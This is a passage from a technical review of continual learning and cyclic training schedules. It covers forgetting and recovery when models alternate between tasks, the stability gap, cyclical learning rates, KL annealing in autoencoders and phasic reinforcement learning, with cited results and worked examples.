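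*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) studies a linear model trained on M tasks in a repeating cycle, with K gradient steps on each task before the next. If one linear model can separate all the tasks, this training converges to the max-margin direction of the combined data. This happens even though each task pulls the weights towards a different direction, and the joint direction may not be a combination of the individual ones. The reason is that the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks along with the loss. Late in training, the K steps on one task move the weights very little compared with their size, so the steps of a cycle nearly add up to a step on the joint loss.

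The proof requires a learning rate of

η < φ²/(2Kβσ³(Mφ + σ))

where φ is the joint margin, σ is the largest singular value of the data (a measure of their overall size), and β is the loss's maximum curvature, 1/4 for the logistic loss. With two tasks, φ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the product ηK has to stay below 0.017. Ten-step phases allow a learning rate of 0.0017, and 500-step phases only 0.00003. The theorem therefore covers long phases only if the model hardly moves in each one. For tasks in random order the limit is 2φ²/(βσ⁴), or 0.08 in this example, and depends on neither K nor M.

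Forgetting depends on how the developer divides the data. Jung and colleagues split the same six examples into two tasks in two ways. When the examples in one task pointed in opposing directions to those in the other, each cycle caused some forgetting, but the amount fell towards zero as training continued. When the two tasks' examples pointed in similar directions, training on one task improved the other. In general, the bound on forgetting in cycle J falls as ln⁴J/J², faster than the bound on the joint loss, which falls as ln²J/J.

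Training to convergence on each task can produce a worse classifier. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko et al., 2023) analyzes this case with a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Each phase is again a projection, now onto the set of weights that classify the task with a margin of at least 1. Cycling reaches a joint solution, but once the weights enter the overlap of these sets, no later phase moves them, so they can stop at its edge with as little as half the best margin. With a fixed number of steps per phase and no penalty, the logistic loss keeps moving the weights towards the direction with the best margin.

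If no linear model separates all the tasks, the joint logistic loss has a unique minimum, assuming that the examples span every direction. Jung and colleagues show that cyclic training approaches it if the developer chooses the learning rate to suit the number of cycles J:

η of order (1/K) × min{1/B, ln J/J}

where B adds up the maximum curvatures of the task losses. As in the conflicting one-weight problem, a constant rate would generally leave a residual swing, so a longer run needs a lower rate. The part of the squared error caused by conflict then falls as ln²J/J². Going from 100 cycles to 1,000 shrinks it by a factor of about 44.

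### Phones that train by day or by night

Sometimes the developer chooses neither the order nor the length of the phases. In federated learning, phones train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. A phone usually takes part only while it is idle, charging and on a free wireless connection, mostly at night. The phones of English speakers in India and America are therefore available at different hours. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Eichner, Koren and colleagues, 2019) cites models for Google's phone keyboard that trained for about 1.2 million steps over four or five days. Dividing each day into six blocks gives about 50,000 steps per block, but only four or five cycles.

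Having few cycles limits how low an error a single model can guarantee. On shuffled data, N steps of gradient descent on a convex loss (one with no separate valleys) whose slope is at most 1 reduce the error to order B/√N, where B limits the size of the weights. But Eichner and colleagues prove that with J cycles of two or more blocks, an error of order B/J remains on some problems, however many steps each block contains. This holds for any method that learns about the losses by evaluating them and their gradients on one example at a time.

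The proof builds a chain of directions that a good solution has to use. The model can learn each direction only once its weights include the one before it, and the directions alternate between those it can learn only from daytime data and those it can learn only from nighttime data. Each cycle therefore adds at most two directions. The chain has 4J directions, so at least half are still missing after J cycles. As with the lines at 10°, only more switches help, because extra steps within a phase achieve nothing.

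For the keyboard figures and four cycles, B/J is about 270 times B/√N, but this ratio overstates the gap that the theorem establishes. With the constants from the simplest version of the proof, cyclic training has an unavoidable error of 0.0026B, while shuffled training guarantees an error of at most 0.0013B, so the proven penalty at this scale is a factor of two. The penalty grows with longer blocks because the shuffled error keeps falling while the cyclic limit stays the same. For smooth losses the limit is lower, of order B²/J², but it still doesn't depend on block length.

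The remedy is to use a separate model for each block. The server trains as before but averages the weights from each block separately, producing one model for the day and another for the night. Together, these models match the guarantee for shuffled data, regardless of the number of blocks. The proof starts from a known result that gradient descent does well on average on the examples it is about to see, in any order. The weights visited during the day are therefore good for daytime data, and so is their average. Training a separate model on each block's data alone would also avoid the conflict, but with six blocks each model would learn from only a sixth of the examples.

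Eichner and colleagues tested this with a small linear classifier that labeled tweets as positive or negative. They sorted 1.6 million tweets into six blocks by time of day and removed some so that two thirds were positive around midnight and one third around noon. A single model kept adapting to the current block's share of positive tweets, so its accuracy on the other blocks swung up and down. Keeping the latest weights from each block did consistently better, and matched or beat a single model trained on shuffled data. Some of this advantage comes from the setup, since a model for midnight can use the fact that most midnight tweets are positive.

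*Distributed Optimization over Block-Cyclic Data* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to many phones training in parallel. On a standard set of small images, it reports test accuracy 6% higher than the usual method, which averages the phones' updates into one model. Both versions work only if the system knows which block a new input belongs to. This is easy when the blocks are times of day, but harder when a chatbot has to decide whether a request calls for its safety training.

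### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

Very wide networks can train almost like linear models, and the projection results then hold approximately. In other networks, the features computed from the inputs change during training, so two tasks have no fixed angle between them. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale each weight's gradient separately, so even in a linear model they might not stop at the nearest solution. The averaging in the federated method relies on convex losses. In a deep network, the average of two good sets of weights can be bad, so Eichner and colleagues suggest using one randomly chosen set from each block instead.

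The most serious difference is the shape of the solution sets. A tiny network that multiplies its input x by two weights, u and v, outputs uv · x. To output at least 1 for the input 1, it needs uv ≥ 1. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are solutions, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), is not. From (−0.5, −0.5), the nearest solution is (−1, −1), and moving there increases the distance to (1, 1) from 2.1 to 2.8. This can't happen in a linear model, where a projection never takes the weights further from a shared solution.

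*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Training such a network to convergence on each classification task, with a very weak pull towards the previous weights, still amounts to a projection. But in one example with four weights and two tasks, training never reaches the joint solution, and forgetting remains catastrophic however often the tasks repeat. Both cyclic and random orders converge, with the error shrinking geometrically, if the weights start close enough to a joint solution and the solution sets are regular enough there.

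## Deep networks that keep returning to old tasks

A linear model that cycles through compatible tasks eventually stops forgetting them. Deep networks have no such guarantee, so researchers have tracked a network's loss or accuracy on one task while it trains on others, to see how much of what it learned survives until the task returns.

### Accuracy builds up despite forgetting

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks on hundreds of small tasks with recurring data. In their framework, SCoLe (Scaling Continual Learning), each task consists of a few classes drawn at random from an image dataset. With CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and ships, the network might train on two classes at a time. A given class returns every 5 tasks on average, and a given pair every 45. After each task, the network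 has to classify images from all ten classes.

A network that could recognize only its current two classes would score at most 20% on this test, and in the first few tasks the networks did no better. But over 500 tasks on handwritten digits, accuracy rose until most versions matched a network trained on shuffled data, and new tasks caused less and less forgetting. Accuracy also rose over 500 or 1,000 tasks on five other datasets, and in four types of network.

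The most reliable version Lesort and colleagues tested used plain gradient descent without momentum and masked the outputs of classes absent from the current task. Without the mask, training on cats and ships also lowers the network's scores for the other eight classes, because they are never the right answer during that task. Networks trained with momentum and no mask could also accumulate knowledge, but they were more sensitive to the learning rate.

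How often a class returned greatly affected its accuracy. On subsets of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, classes that appeared more than once every ten tasks reached over half the accuracy of shuffled training. In another experiment, some classes appeared much more often than others, and only the frequent ones improved during training. For classes that appeared in 1% to 10% of tasks, the narrowest network averaged 15% accuracy and the widest 32%. The widest network reached only 1.6% on classes ten times rarer.

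This suggests a form of replay that needs little computation. Lesort and colleagues replayed only classes that returned every 10 to 100 tasks, reasoning that more frequent classes didn't need help and that replaying rarer ones would take too much computation. Their method added 21% to the computation, compared with 873% for replaying every earlier class, and it beat random replay with the same budget.

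SCoLe's tasks are compatible, since a picture of a cat has the same label whichever other class appears in the task. The experiments therefore show that a deep network can find a shared solution through repetition, but not what would happen if two tasks required different answers to the same input.

### What remains after a task is forgotten

Before building SCoLe, Lesort and colleagues tracked a network's accuracy on a single task made of five CIFAR-100 classes. Between training sessions on that task, the network trained on other classes with scrambled pixels, which should especially disrupt a network that looks for patterns among neighboring pixels. Accuracy on the original task collapsed after every session, even when the task returned every five tasks.

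They then gave copies of the network one pass through the original task's data before testing them. If the task never returned, the score after this brief retraining declined only slowly. If it did return, the score tended to rise from visit to visit, and faster when visits were more frequent. The network was accumulating something useful that didn't show up when it was tested without retraining.

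*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result. When a language model began training on a second task, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps. The experimenters then took copies of the model saved during the second task, retrained them on half of the first task's data, and tested them on the other half, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing the test examples. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy saved at the end.

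A model can lose a behavior much sooner than the internal features that support it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and then on only one behaved similarly.

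The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate η. The time until the behavior disappears is proportional to 1/η, while the time until the features decay is proportional to 1/η², because noise accumulated over many updates causes this decay. Halving the learning rate and doubling the length of a phase would therefore suppress the old behavior about as much, but the phase would take up only half as large a fraction of the time before the features are lost. Luo and colleagues also delayed or prevented the decay by pulling the weights towards their original values, but weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, sped it up.

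Relearning doesn't always make the next round of forgetting slower. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Speckmann and Eimer (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80% of the time. They then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the obstacle grid fell to 10% or less, and repeated the cycle. In six of ten runs, forgetting took longer each time. In the other four, the agent forgot and relearned at fairly regular intervals, which looks like a limit cycle. The agent didn't forget faster over time or lose the ability to relearn in any of the runs.

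Human learners benefit from reviewing material just before they would forget it, so Speckmann and Eimer tried two flashcard-style scheduling systems on 15 grid tasks. Neither clearly beat a scheduler based on the agent's prediction errors, and random selection's average was surprisingly close to all three. One reason may be that tasks help each other unequally. Training on a door-unlocking task also taught the agent much of a related task with a key, but training on the key task helped less with the door task. A schedule based on each task's own score doesn't account for this.

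### Recovery before a task returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in *Reawakening knowledge* that when a model trains on a long, repeating cycle of tasks, its loss on the first task can peak long before that task returns, then fall while the model is still training on the others. If every task in the cycle caused a little more forgetting, the loss would be highest just before the first task returned.

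The researchers used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each task was a news article, usually cut to its first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In each pass, they trained the model for ten plain gradient steps on one article, then ten on the next, in a randomly chosen order that stayed the same in every pass. Most experiments used 25 articles and five passes. After training on each article, they measured the loss on all the articles.

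The main run used 100 articles and the 1-billion-parameter model. The loss on the first article fell sharply during its ten steps, then rose as the model trained on the others. In the second pass, this loss peaked around article 60 and then declined, so the model had recovered more than half of what it forgot during that pass before it trained on the first article again. The other articles followed the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues call anticipatory recovery. The model never saw two articles in the same context, so it could not learn from the text that one followed another.

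They measure the effect with a recovery score:

recovery score = (L_max − L_before)/(L_max − L_after)

L_after is the loss immediately after a visit, L_max is the highest loss before the next visit, and L_before is the loss when the next visit begins, each averaged over the articles. If the loss rises from 0.5 to 2.0 and then falls to 1.1, the score is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. If the loss keeps rising until the next visit, the score is zero.

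Larger models had higher scores, with a sharp rise between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Pretraining strengthened the effect but wasn't necessary. Models trained from random weights needed at least eight layers and a width of at least 512 to show noticeable recovery. Recovery also appeared in image models but was strongest in language models.

Models recovered more when they could fit each article better before moving on. More steps per article and the Adam optimizer increased recovery, while longer articles and frozen layers reduced it. At the usual learning rate, one step per article produced no recovery. A rate ten times higher produced a little, but dividing the same total update among more steps worked better. Longer phases produced more recovery between visits here, which is hard to reconcile with the view that short phases are always safer.

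Recovery disappeared when the researchers kept the first article in place but shuffled the rest in every pass. The loss on the first article then rose until the article returned. But with 25 articles, some recovery remained when only the first and last kept their places, so it was enough for the same article always to come just before the first. Recovery also occurred when 20 articles in a fixed order were followed by 20 to 100 new ones that never appeared again.

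A fixed order also reduced the online loss, which is the loss on each article just before the model trains on it. The comparison used 100 articles of up to 512 tokens and left out the first pass, when every article was new.

| Model size | Fixed order | Shuffled in each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

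For the model with 1 billion parameters, the fixed order lowered the online loss by about a third. Online loss is a suitable measure for a system that has to perform well on whatever comes next. However, a model can score well on it by recovering on each article just as that article comes up again, so the result doesn't establish that a fixed order gives a lower average loss on all the articles at once. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same articles, so their results concern memory for those texts, not performance on new ones.

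The evidence suggests that neighboring articles come to use similar weights, which is a simpler explanation than the model learning to predict the order of training. Training on an article reduced the loss on the one before it nearly as much as on the one after it. When Yang and colleagues projected the output layer's weights onto three dimensions, the weights traced a helix, with one turn per pass. Towards the end of each turn, the weights approached where they had been when the model last trained on the first article. The turns gradually tightened as the model approached weights with a low loss on every article.

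The paper reproduces the effect with a toy model. Task i has a data point x_i and the loss

ℓ_i(P, w) = ½‖Px_i − f_i(w)‖²

The matrix P, which gives each data point a position, changes slowly, while the vector w changes fast enough to solve the current task completely. In the simplest version f_i(w) = w, so after training on task i, w equals Px_i. When training moves to the next task, the small step on P moves the new task's position towards w, which still equals the previous task's position. Over many passes, differences between neighboring tasks shrink quickly, while differences between tasks half a cycle apart shrink slowly. The positions end up roughly on a circle, in the order of training.

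The loss on task 1 after training on task i is then half the squared distance between their positions. On a circle of radius 1 with T evenly spaced tasks, this is

1 − cos(2π(i − 1)/T)

which rises until the middle of the cycle and then falls, much like the loss in the 100-article run. The match has limits. Recovery in the toy model keeps growing for many passes, while in the language models it is strongest within two or three. The toy model also doesn't explain why language models recover more than image models.

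The articles share one next-token prediction loss, and a large enough network can memorize them all, so they do not conflict like the objectives in the one-weight problem. A schedule with only two phases also has no series of intermediate tasks during which recovery could begin. Anticipatory recovery is therefore weak evidence that a model alternating between two conflicting objectives would recover by itself.

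### The drop just after a switch

Accuracy on an old task can fall steeply in the first steps after a switch and then recover while training on the new task continues, even when replay keeps some old data in every batch to prevent forgetting. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named this drop the stability gap in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*. They found it in image classifiers that used replay, and in others that penalized changes to the weights or the outputs.

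Their explanation starts from the two parts of the gradient:

gradient = α × (new-task gradient) + (1 − α) × (old-task gradient)

When training switches to a new task, the network has usually just converged on the old tasks, so their gradient is close to zero. Even with replay, the first steps follow the new task's gradient almost alone. These steps raise the loss on the old tasks, their gradient grows, and the network begins to relearn what it has lost. Replay therefore preserves the old tasks at least partly by restoring performance after it has dropped.

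A proximal term has the same weakness. The gradient of a squared distance from the saved weights is zero at those weights, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. Gradient episodic memory, a replay method, fits the explanation less well. It changes any update that would increase the loss on stored examples, and in the experiments it often made large corrections at a switch, but its stability gap was still bigger than that of ordinary replay.

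Better replay would not remove the problem. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on five image tasks, adding one at a time and keeping all the data from earlier tasks for replay. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely when they added a new one.

Two linear tasks, A and B, are enough to reproduce this. Suppose their lines of solutions meet at 45°, and training starts on A's line, away from the crossing, and takes small steps on the sum of both losses. A's gradient is zero on that line, so the first step depends only on B and moves the weights off it. A's loss rises to about 8% of B's starting loss, then returns to zero as the weights approach the crossing. Moving straight along A's line would have led to the same point without raising A's loss.

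Hess and colleagues argue that deep networks probably have such paths too. They cite earlier experiments in which a network first learned one task and then trained on that task together with others. The loss on the first task stayed low along a straight line between the weights before and after the joint training. Getting training to follow such a path is difficult. They tried removing the part of each update that conflicted with the old tasks, but found no clear and consistent benefit.

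Momentum carried across the switch can make the drop worse. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* cites Kamath and colleagues (2024) as showing that gradient descent with momentum departs from a low-loss path at each switch, even when every task comes from the same distribution. But momentum can't be the only cause, because the drop also occurs in the linear example, which doesn't use momentum.

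Much of the drop takes place in the output layer. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, tested the same networks with two different classifiers. One was the ordinary trained output layer, and the other instead assigned each image to the class whose average internal features were closest to the image's own. On CIFAR-100 divided into five tasks, accuracy on an old task fell by up to 54% of its starting value with the output layer and 14% with the averages.

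The averages came from all the training data so far, which a real system might not have. With averages from a limited set of stored examples, the drop was 24%, still less than half the original drop. Łapacz and colleagues tested only once per pass through the data, so both classifiers may have had larger drops between tests.

The same drop and recovery occur in larger models and in reinforcement learning. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports this pattern in the general abilities of language models that continue training on medical text, and also attributes it to a temporary imbalance between the gradients.

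Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the gap with four reinforcement learning algorithms on simple balancing problems, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Each problem came in three versions with the same physics and rewards but differently transformed observations, and an extra input identified the version. The agents could learn all three versions together, and after a new one was introduced, they trained on equal amounts of experience from every version so far. Even so, averaged over 50 runs, each algorithm's performance on an earlier version dropped sharply after at least one switch, then partly or fully recovered.

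Pusch and colleagues cleared the optimizer's memory at each switch, so momentum from earlier tasks can't explain the drops. The drops also occurred in a control experiment that kept this memory. They also tested weights along straight lines between each agent's weights at the ends of successive phases. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first version stayed high along these lines, although it had fallen sharply during training. For the other two, it fell along the lines as well.

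Developers can try to make the switch gentler. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), gradually raising the weight of new examples from zero substantially reduced the drop compared with a sudden switch. In the linear example, a small weight on B gives A's gradient time to pull the weights back, so they stay close to A's line as they move towards the crossing. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimizer that instead strengthens the pull towards earlier weights after a switch, and reports much better retention than with Adam.

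### Testing at every step

A test at the end of each phase can miss the stability gap completely, because the network has had time to relearn the earlier tasks. To measure how much such tests miss, De Lange and colleagues recorded the network's lowest accuracy on each earlier task after learning it, then averaged these lows. They divided 100 classes of images into 20 tasks and used replay. At the end of training, accuracy averaged 32.9% across all the tasks.

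| Steps between tests | Average lowest accuracy on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |

The minimums can occur at different times for different tasks, so the network may never have been this bad at all of them at once. But a user who needed a task when performance on it was at its minimum would have found that the network had almost completely lost the ability to do it.

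Some differences are also clearer in the lowest accuracy than in the final accuracy. In another experiment, the three tasks were to recognize the same handwritten digits at different angles. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80°, final accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points, but the average lowest accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Testing only at both switches is enough to distinguish a limit cycle from dominance in the one-weight problem, but it would miss any drop that begins and ends within a phase. It can also understate forgetting in a long cycle. In the 100-article run, a test just before the first article returned would have missed more than half of the forgetting.

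Testing after every update takes a lot of compute, but the tests can use a subset of the test set and become less frequent as training continues. De Lange and colleagues used 1,000 examples per task. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps after a switch, and every 250 steps after that.

### When faster switching does not help

If forgetting happens mostly in the first few steps after a switch, shortening a phase from 500 steps to 100 may prevent little of it. Shorter phases also leave less time to learn. Lesort and colleagues varied the number of steps per task over 1,000 tasks on CIFAR-10 and found that more steps improved accuracy up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned. However, they kept the number of tasks constant, so shorter phases also meant less training in total. The experiment doesn't show that short phases would give lower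 accuracy with the same total number of steps.

Clearer evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) trained an agent to control a simulated humanoid, alternating between a version with small legs and one with big legs. The agent's network was linked to a chain of seven hidden networks, each changing more slowly than the one before, which pulled its behavior towards what it had done earlier. When the versions switched every million steps, the agent kept improving on both over 20 million steps, while none of the standard agents learned both. It also coped with slower switching, but struggled to change between versions when switching was much faster.

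Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that the network may have had trouble representing both behaviors at once, since no input indicated which body it was controlling. They also speculate that their method consolidates skills better when they are practiced in blocks, as people may do with complex movements.

The scoring could also have favored longer phases, because it counted only the agents' reward on the current task. If two tasks conflict, long phases let the model adapt to each in turn, while short ones hold it at a compromise that may be poor for both. In the one-weight problem with equal curvatures and a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss on the current objective is about 0.17 with 50-step phases and 0.45 with one-step phases, but the sum of the two losses at a switch is almost twice as high with 50-step phases.

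A standard agent without the hidden networks failed to learn both versions at any switching speed, and with slower switching its rewards on both declined over time. Learning one version seemed to leave the network in a state that made the other hard to relearn.

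## Cycling the learning rate, a regularizer or an auxiliary loss

A schedule can also keep the task and data the same while repeatedly raising and lowering one setting, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty or of a secondary loss that supports the main one. Developers mostly use these cycles to reach a better solution to a single problem.

### Cyclical learning rates

Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, raised the learning rate in a straight line from a lower bound to an upper one, lowered it again, and repeated this throughout training:

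η = η_min + (η_max − η_min) × (1 − |t/s − 2c + 1|)

Here t counts steps, s is half the length of a cycle, and c is the number of the current cycle, starting from 1. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way reached 81.4% accuracy in 25,000 steps, while the standard schedule took 70,000. Accuracy peaked at the end of each cycle, when the learning rate was lowest.

Smith tested whether the falling rate alone explained the gain by lowering the rate once, from 0.007 to 0.001, and keeping it there. This control run reached only 78.5%, and Smith concluded that raising the rate mattered too. But in the cyclical run Smith also cut both bounds tenfold after 16,000 steps and again after 22,000, so the control finished at a rate about a hundred times higher. With the Adam optimizer, cycling gave 79.8% after 25,000 steps and 81.1% after 70,000, no better than the 81.4% from a fixed rate.

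Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, lowered the rate along a cosine curve and then returned it to the maximum in one jump, which they called a warm restart:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πT/T_i))

T is the time since the last restart, and T_i is the length of the current cycle. A restart resets only the learning rate and keeps the weights. The table shows error rates on two image datasets, each the median of five runs limited to 200 passes through the data.

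| Schedule | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate drops in steps | 4.13% | 20.21% |
| Restart every 50 passes | 4.17% | 19.99% |
| Restart every 100 passes | 4.07% | 19.87% |
| Restarts after 10, 30, 70 and 150 passes | 4.03% | 19.58% |
| One cosine decay, no restart | 3.86% | 19.98% |

On CIFAR-10 the best schedule had no restarts. The main advantage of restarting was speed, since runs with short early cycles reached a good error rate two to four times sooner than runs with the stepwise schedule. A restart temporarily makes the model worse, so Loshchilov and Hutter always used the weights from the end of the last complete cycle.

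Cycling the learning rate changes how far each step moves the weights but leaves the objective the same. Every batch has a slightly different loss, and a lower rate makes the weights swing less between batches, as in the one-weight problem. A restart raises the rate again, so it can look like forgetting followed by relearning, even though the model hasn't improved on one objective by getting worse at another.

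Restarts may also move the weights to a different solution. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) mentions the popular explanation that restarts free training from poor local optima, but notes that Loshchilov and Hutter did not claim to have observed this. Their best indirect evidence is that combining the predictions of three snapshots, taken at the ends of three cycles, cut the CIFAR-10 error from 4.03% to 3.51%. Combining three separately trained networks was about as good. The snapshots must therefore make somewhat different mistakes, perhaps partly because they had trained for different lengths of time.

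Developers of large language models now mostly decay the learning rate once instead of cycling it. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), a single cosine decay used to be standard, but mainstream projects have recently adopted warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for most of training and lowers it at the end. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many models still use a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. In *Straight to Zero*'s (2025) experiments, a linear decay to zero beat both a cyclical schedule and warmup-stable-decay. Researchers still use cyclical rates as a baseline, for example in *SOLAR* (2026).

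### Data seen while the rate decays

The data a model sees while the rate is falling can have an unusually lasting effect, and a single weight is enough to show why. Suppose each batch has its own optimum, scattered around the joint one. With curvature a, a step at rate η moves the weight a fraction ηa of the way to the current batch's optimum, and so keeps only 1 − ηa of what earlier batches contributed. The batch at step t therefore ends up with this share of the final weight:

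η_t a × (product of 1 − η_s a over all later steps s)

If ηa stays at 0.1, the last 20 batches have 88% of the influence on the final weight, because later steps have erased nearly all the effect of older batches. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero over the last 1,000 steps, the most influential batch comes about 100 steps before the end, and the last 300 batches have 99% of the influence. The final weight then averages over many more batches, so more of their noise cancels and the loss falls.

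In a flat direction, where the curvature is a thousand times smaller, all 1,000 steps of the decay contribute only about 5% of the final weight, and the rest comes from earlier training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar picture from Wen and colleagues, in which training follows a river along the bottom of a steep valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the valley's walls as they move downstream. Lowering the rate lets them sink to the valley floor, which is why the loss starts falling faster as soon as the decay begins.

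Developers use this by saving their best data for the decay. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two learning rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated data in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the extra curated data had the best benchmark score, 38.10. With a cosine schedule, the extra curated data made the score slightly worse. The report tentatively attributes this to the learning rate being too low by then for the model to adapt. Both schedules lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, but the cosine schedule had almost finished doing so by the last 10% of training. If the other schedule's decay was linear, the cosine schedule's average rate over that period was only about a fifth as high, which makes the explanation plausible.

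The end of training is not always the best place for high-quality data. *Straight to Zero* found that, after a decay to zero, models had the lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end, as the one-weight calculation predicts. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured a finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the order the model had seen them. It then trained several models, inserting the same high-quality data into a different tenth of each run. The best place was the tenth where the finished model's loss had been lowest, which could be well before the end when the learning rate fell in steps.

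### Cycling the weight of a regularizer

A regularizer is a term in the loss that discourages complicated or extreme solutions. Changing its weight changes the objective, though less abruptly than switching between two tasks does.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, did this with variational autoencoders. Such a model has an encoder, which turns a text into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers called codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the text from a code drawn from that distribution. The loss is

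L = reconstruction error + β × KL(encoder's distribution, prior)

The prior is a fixed bell-shaped distribution, the same for every text. When codes are kept close to it, a code drawn at random from the prior will usually decode into a sensible sentence. The standard model uses β = 1.

With text, this objective often collapses, meaning that the regularizer (the KL term) dominates. The decoder predicts each word from the code and the correct earlier words. Early in training the codes are close to random noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the words alone. Storing information in the code then no longer reduces the reconstruction error but still raises the KL term, so the encoder learns to give every text the same distribution. The KL term falls almost to zero, and the model becomes an ordinary language model with a useless code.

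A common remedy is to start with β at 0 and raise it to 1 once, which gives the encoder time to learn informative codes before the penalty applies. Fu and colleagues used four cycles instead. In each cycle, β rises from 0 to 1 during the first half and stays at 1 for the second. In a run of 40,000 steps, each cycle has 5,000 steps of rising β followed by 5,000 at full weight.

They repeat it because the decoder gets better codes to learn from each time. In the first cycle, the decoder starts with codes from an untrained encoder. When β returns to 0, the encoder has already trained under the full objective, so its codes carry some information, and the decoder can learn to use them while the penalty is off. This can't happen in the one-weight problem, where the starting point stops mattering. A temporary change of objective can have a lasting benefit only if training on the full objective can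 settle on more than one solution. Here, one solution uses the code and another ignores it.

Fu and colleagues cycled the KL weight (β) and the learning rate separately on a standard collection of news text. In the runs where β did not cycle, it rose once.

| What cycled | Reconstruction error | KL term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 101.93 | 0.858 | 102.78 |
| KL weight | 101.30 | 1.457 | 102.76 |
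| Learning rate | 101.74 | 0.748 | 102.49 |
| Both | 100.61 | 1.897 | 102.51 |

A higher KL term means that the code carries more information. Fu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from cycling the KL weight, β. That is true for how much the model uses its code, but the total loss barely changed when they cycled β, and its small improvement came from cycling the learning rate. Cycling β therefore mainly changed the balance between the two terms of the loss.

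That balance mattered more in a model that generated replies in telephone conversations. Cycling the KL term's weight raised the term from 0.265 to 4.104 and made the replies closer to the real ones on a standard measure of word overlap. In response to a remark about choosing a college, the model trained with a single rise in the weight kept giving variants of "i'm not sure", while the one trained with cycling gave varied replies.

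Lowering the penalty permanently did not work as well. When the KL weight rose only once, to a maximum of 0.5, the KL term on news text reached 9.6, but the total loss, computed with the KL term at full weight, increased to 107. The cyclical schedule avoids most of this increase because each cycle ends with a long stretch of training on the full objective.

Weight decay is another regularizer that can vary during training. Smith (2022), in *General Cyclical Training of Neural Networks*, argues that training should be easy at the start and end and harder in the middle. In Smith's experiments, weight decay rose from a minimum to a maximum during the first quarter of training and then fell back linearly, completing one cycle per run. The table gives test accuracy for image classifiers trained with Smith's tuned constant weight decay, with a range whose average equals that constant, and with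 the best range tried.

| Dataset | Constant | Cycled, same average | Cycled, best range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.33% | 97.45% | 97.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | 86.68% | 87.35% | 87.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.82% | 84.27% | 84.44% |
| ImageNet | 80.27% | 80.50% | 80.50% |

The gains are small but appear on every dataset, and the middle column shows that they don't depend on a higher average weight decay. The largest gain is on the smallest dataset, where a regularizer usually matters most. Each figure is a mean of only four runs, or two for ImageNet. The last column also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it reports the best of three ranges.

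### Phasic Policy Gradient

An auxiliary loss trains a model on a second task only because doing so helps with the main one. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) gave such a loss its own training phases in reinforcement learning. An agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and usually a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow. Comparing the actual reward with the prediction shows whether an action turned out better than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, often trains the policy and value function in one network. Features learned for one can then help the other, but the gradients from the two objectives can also interfere.

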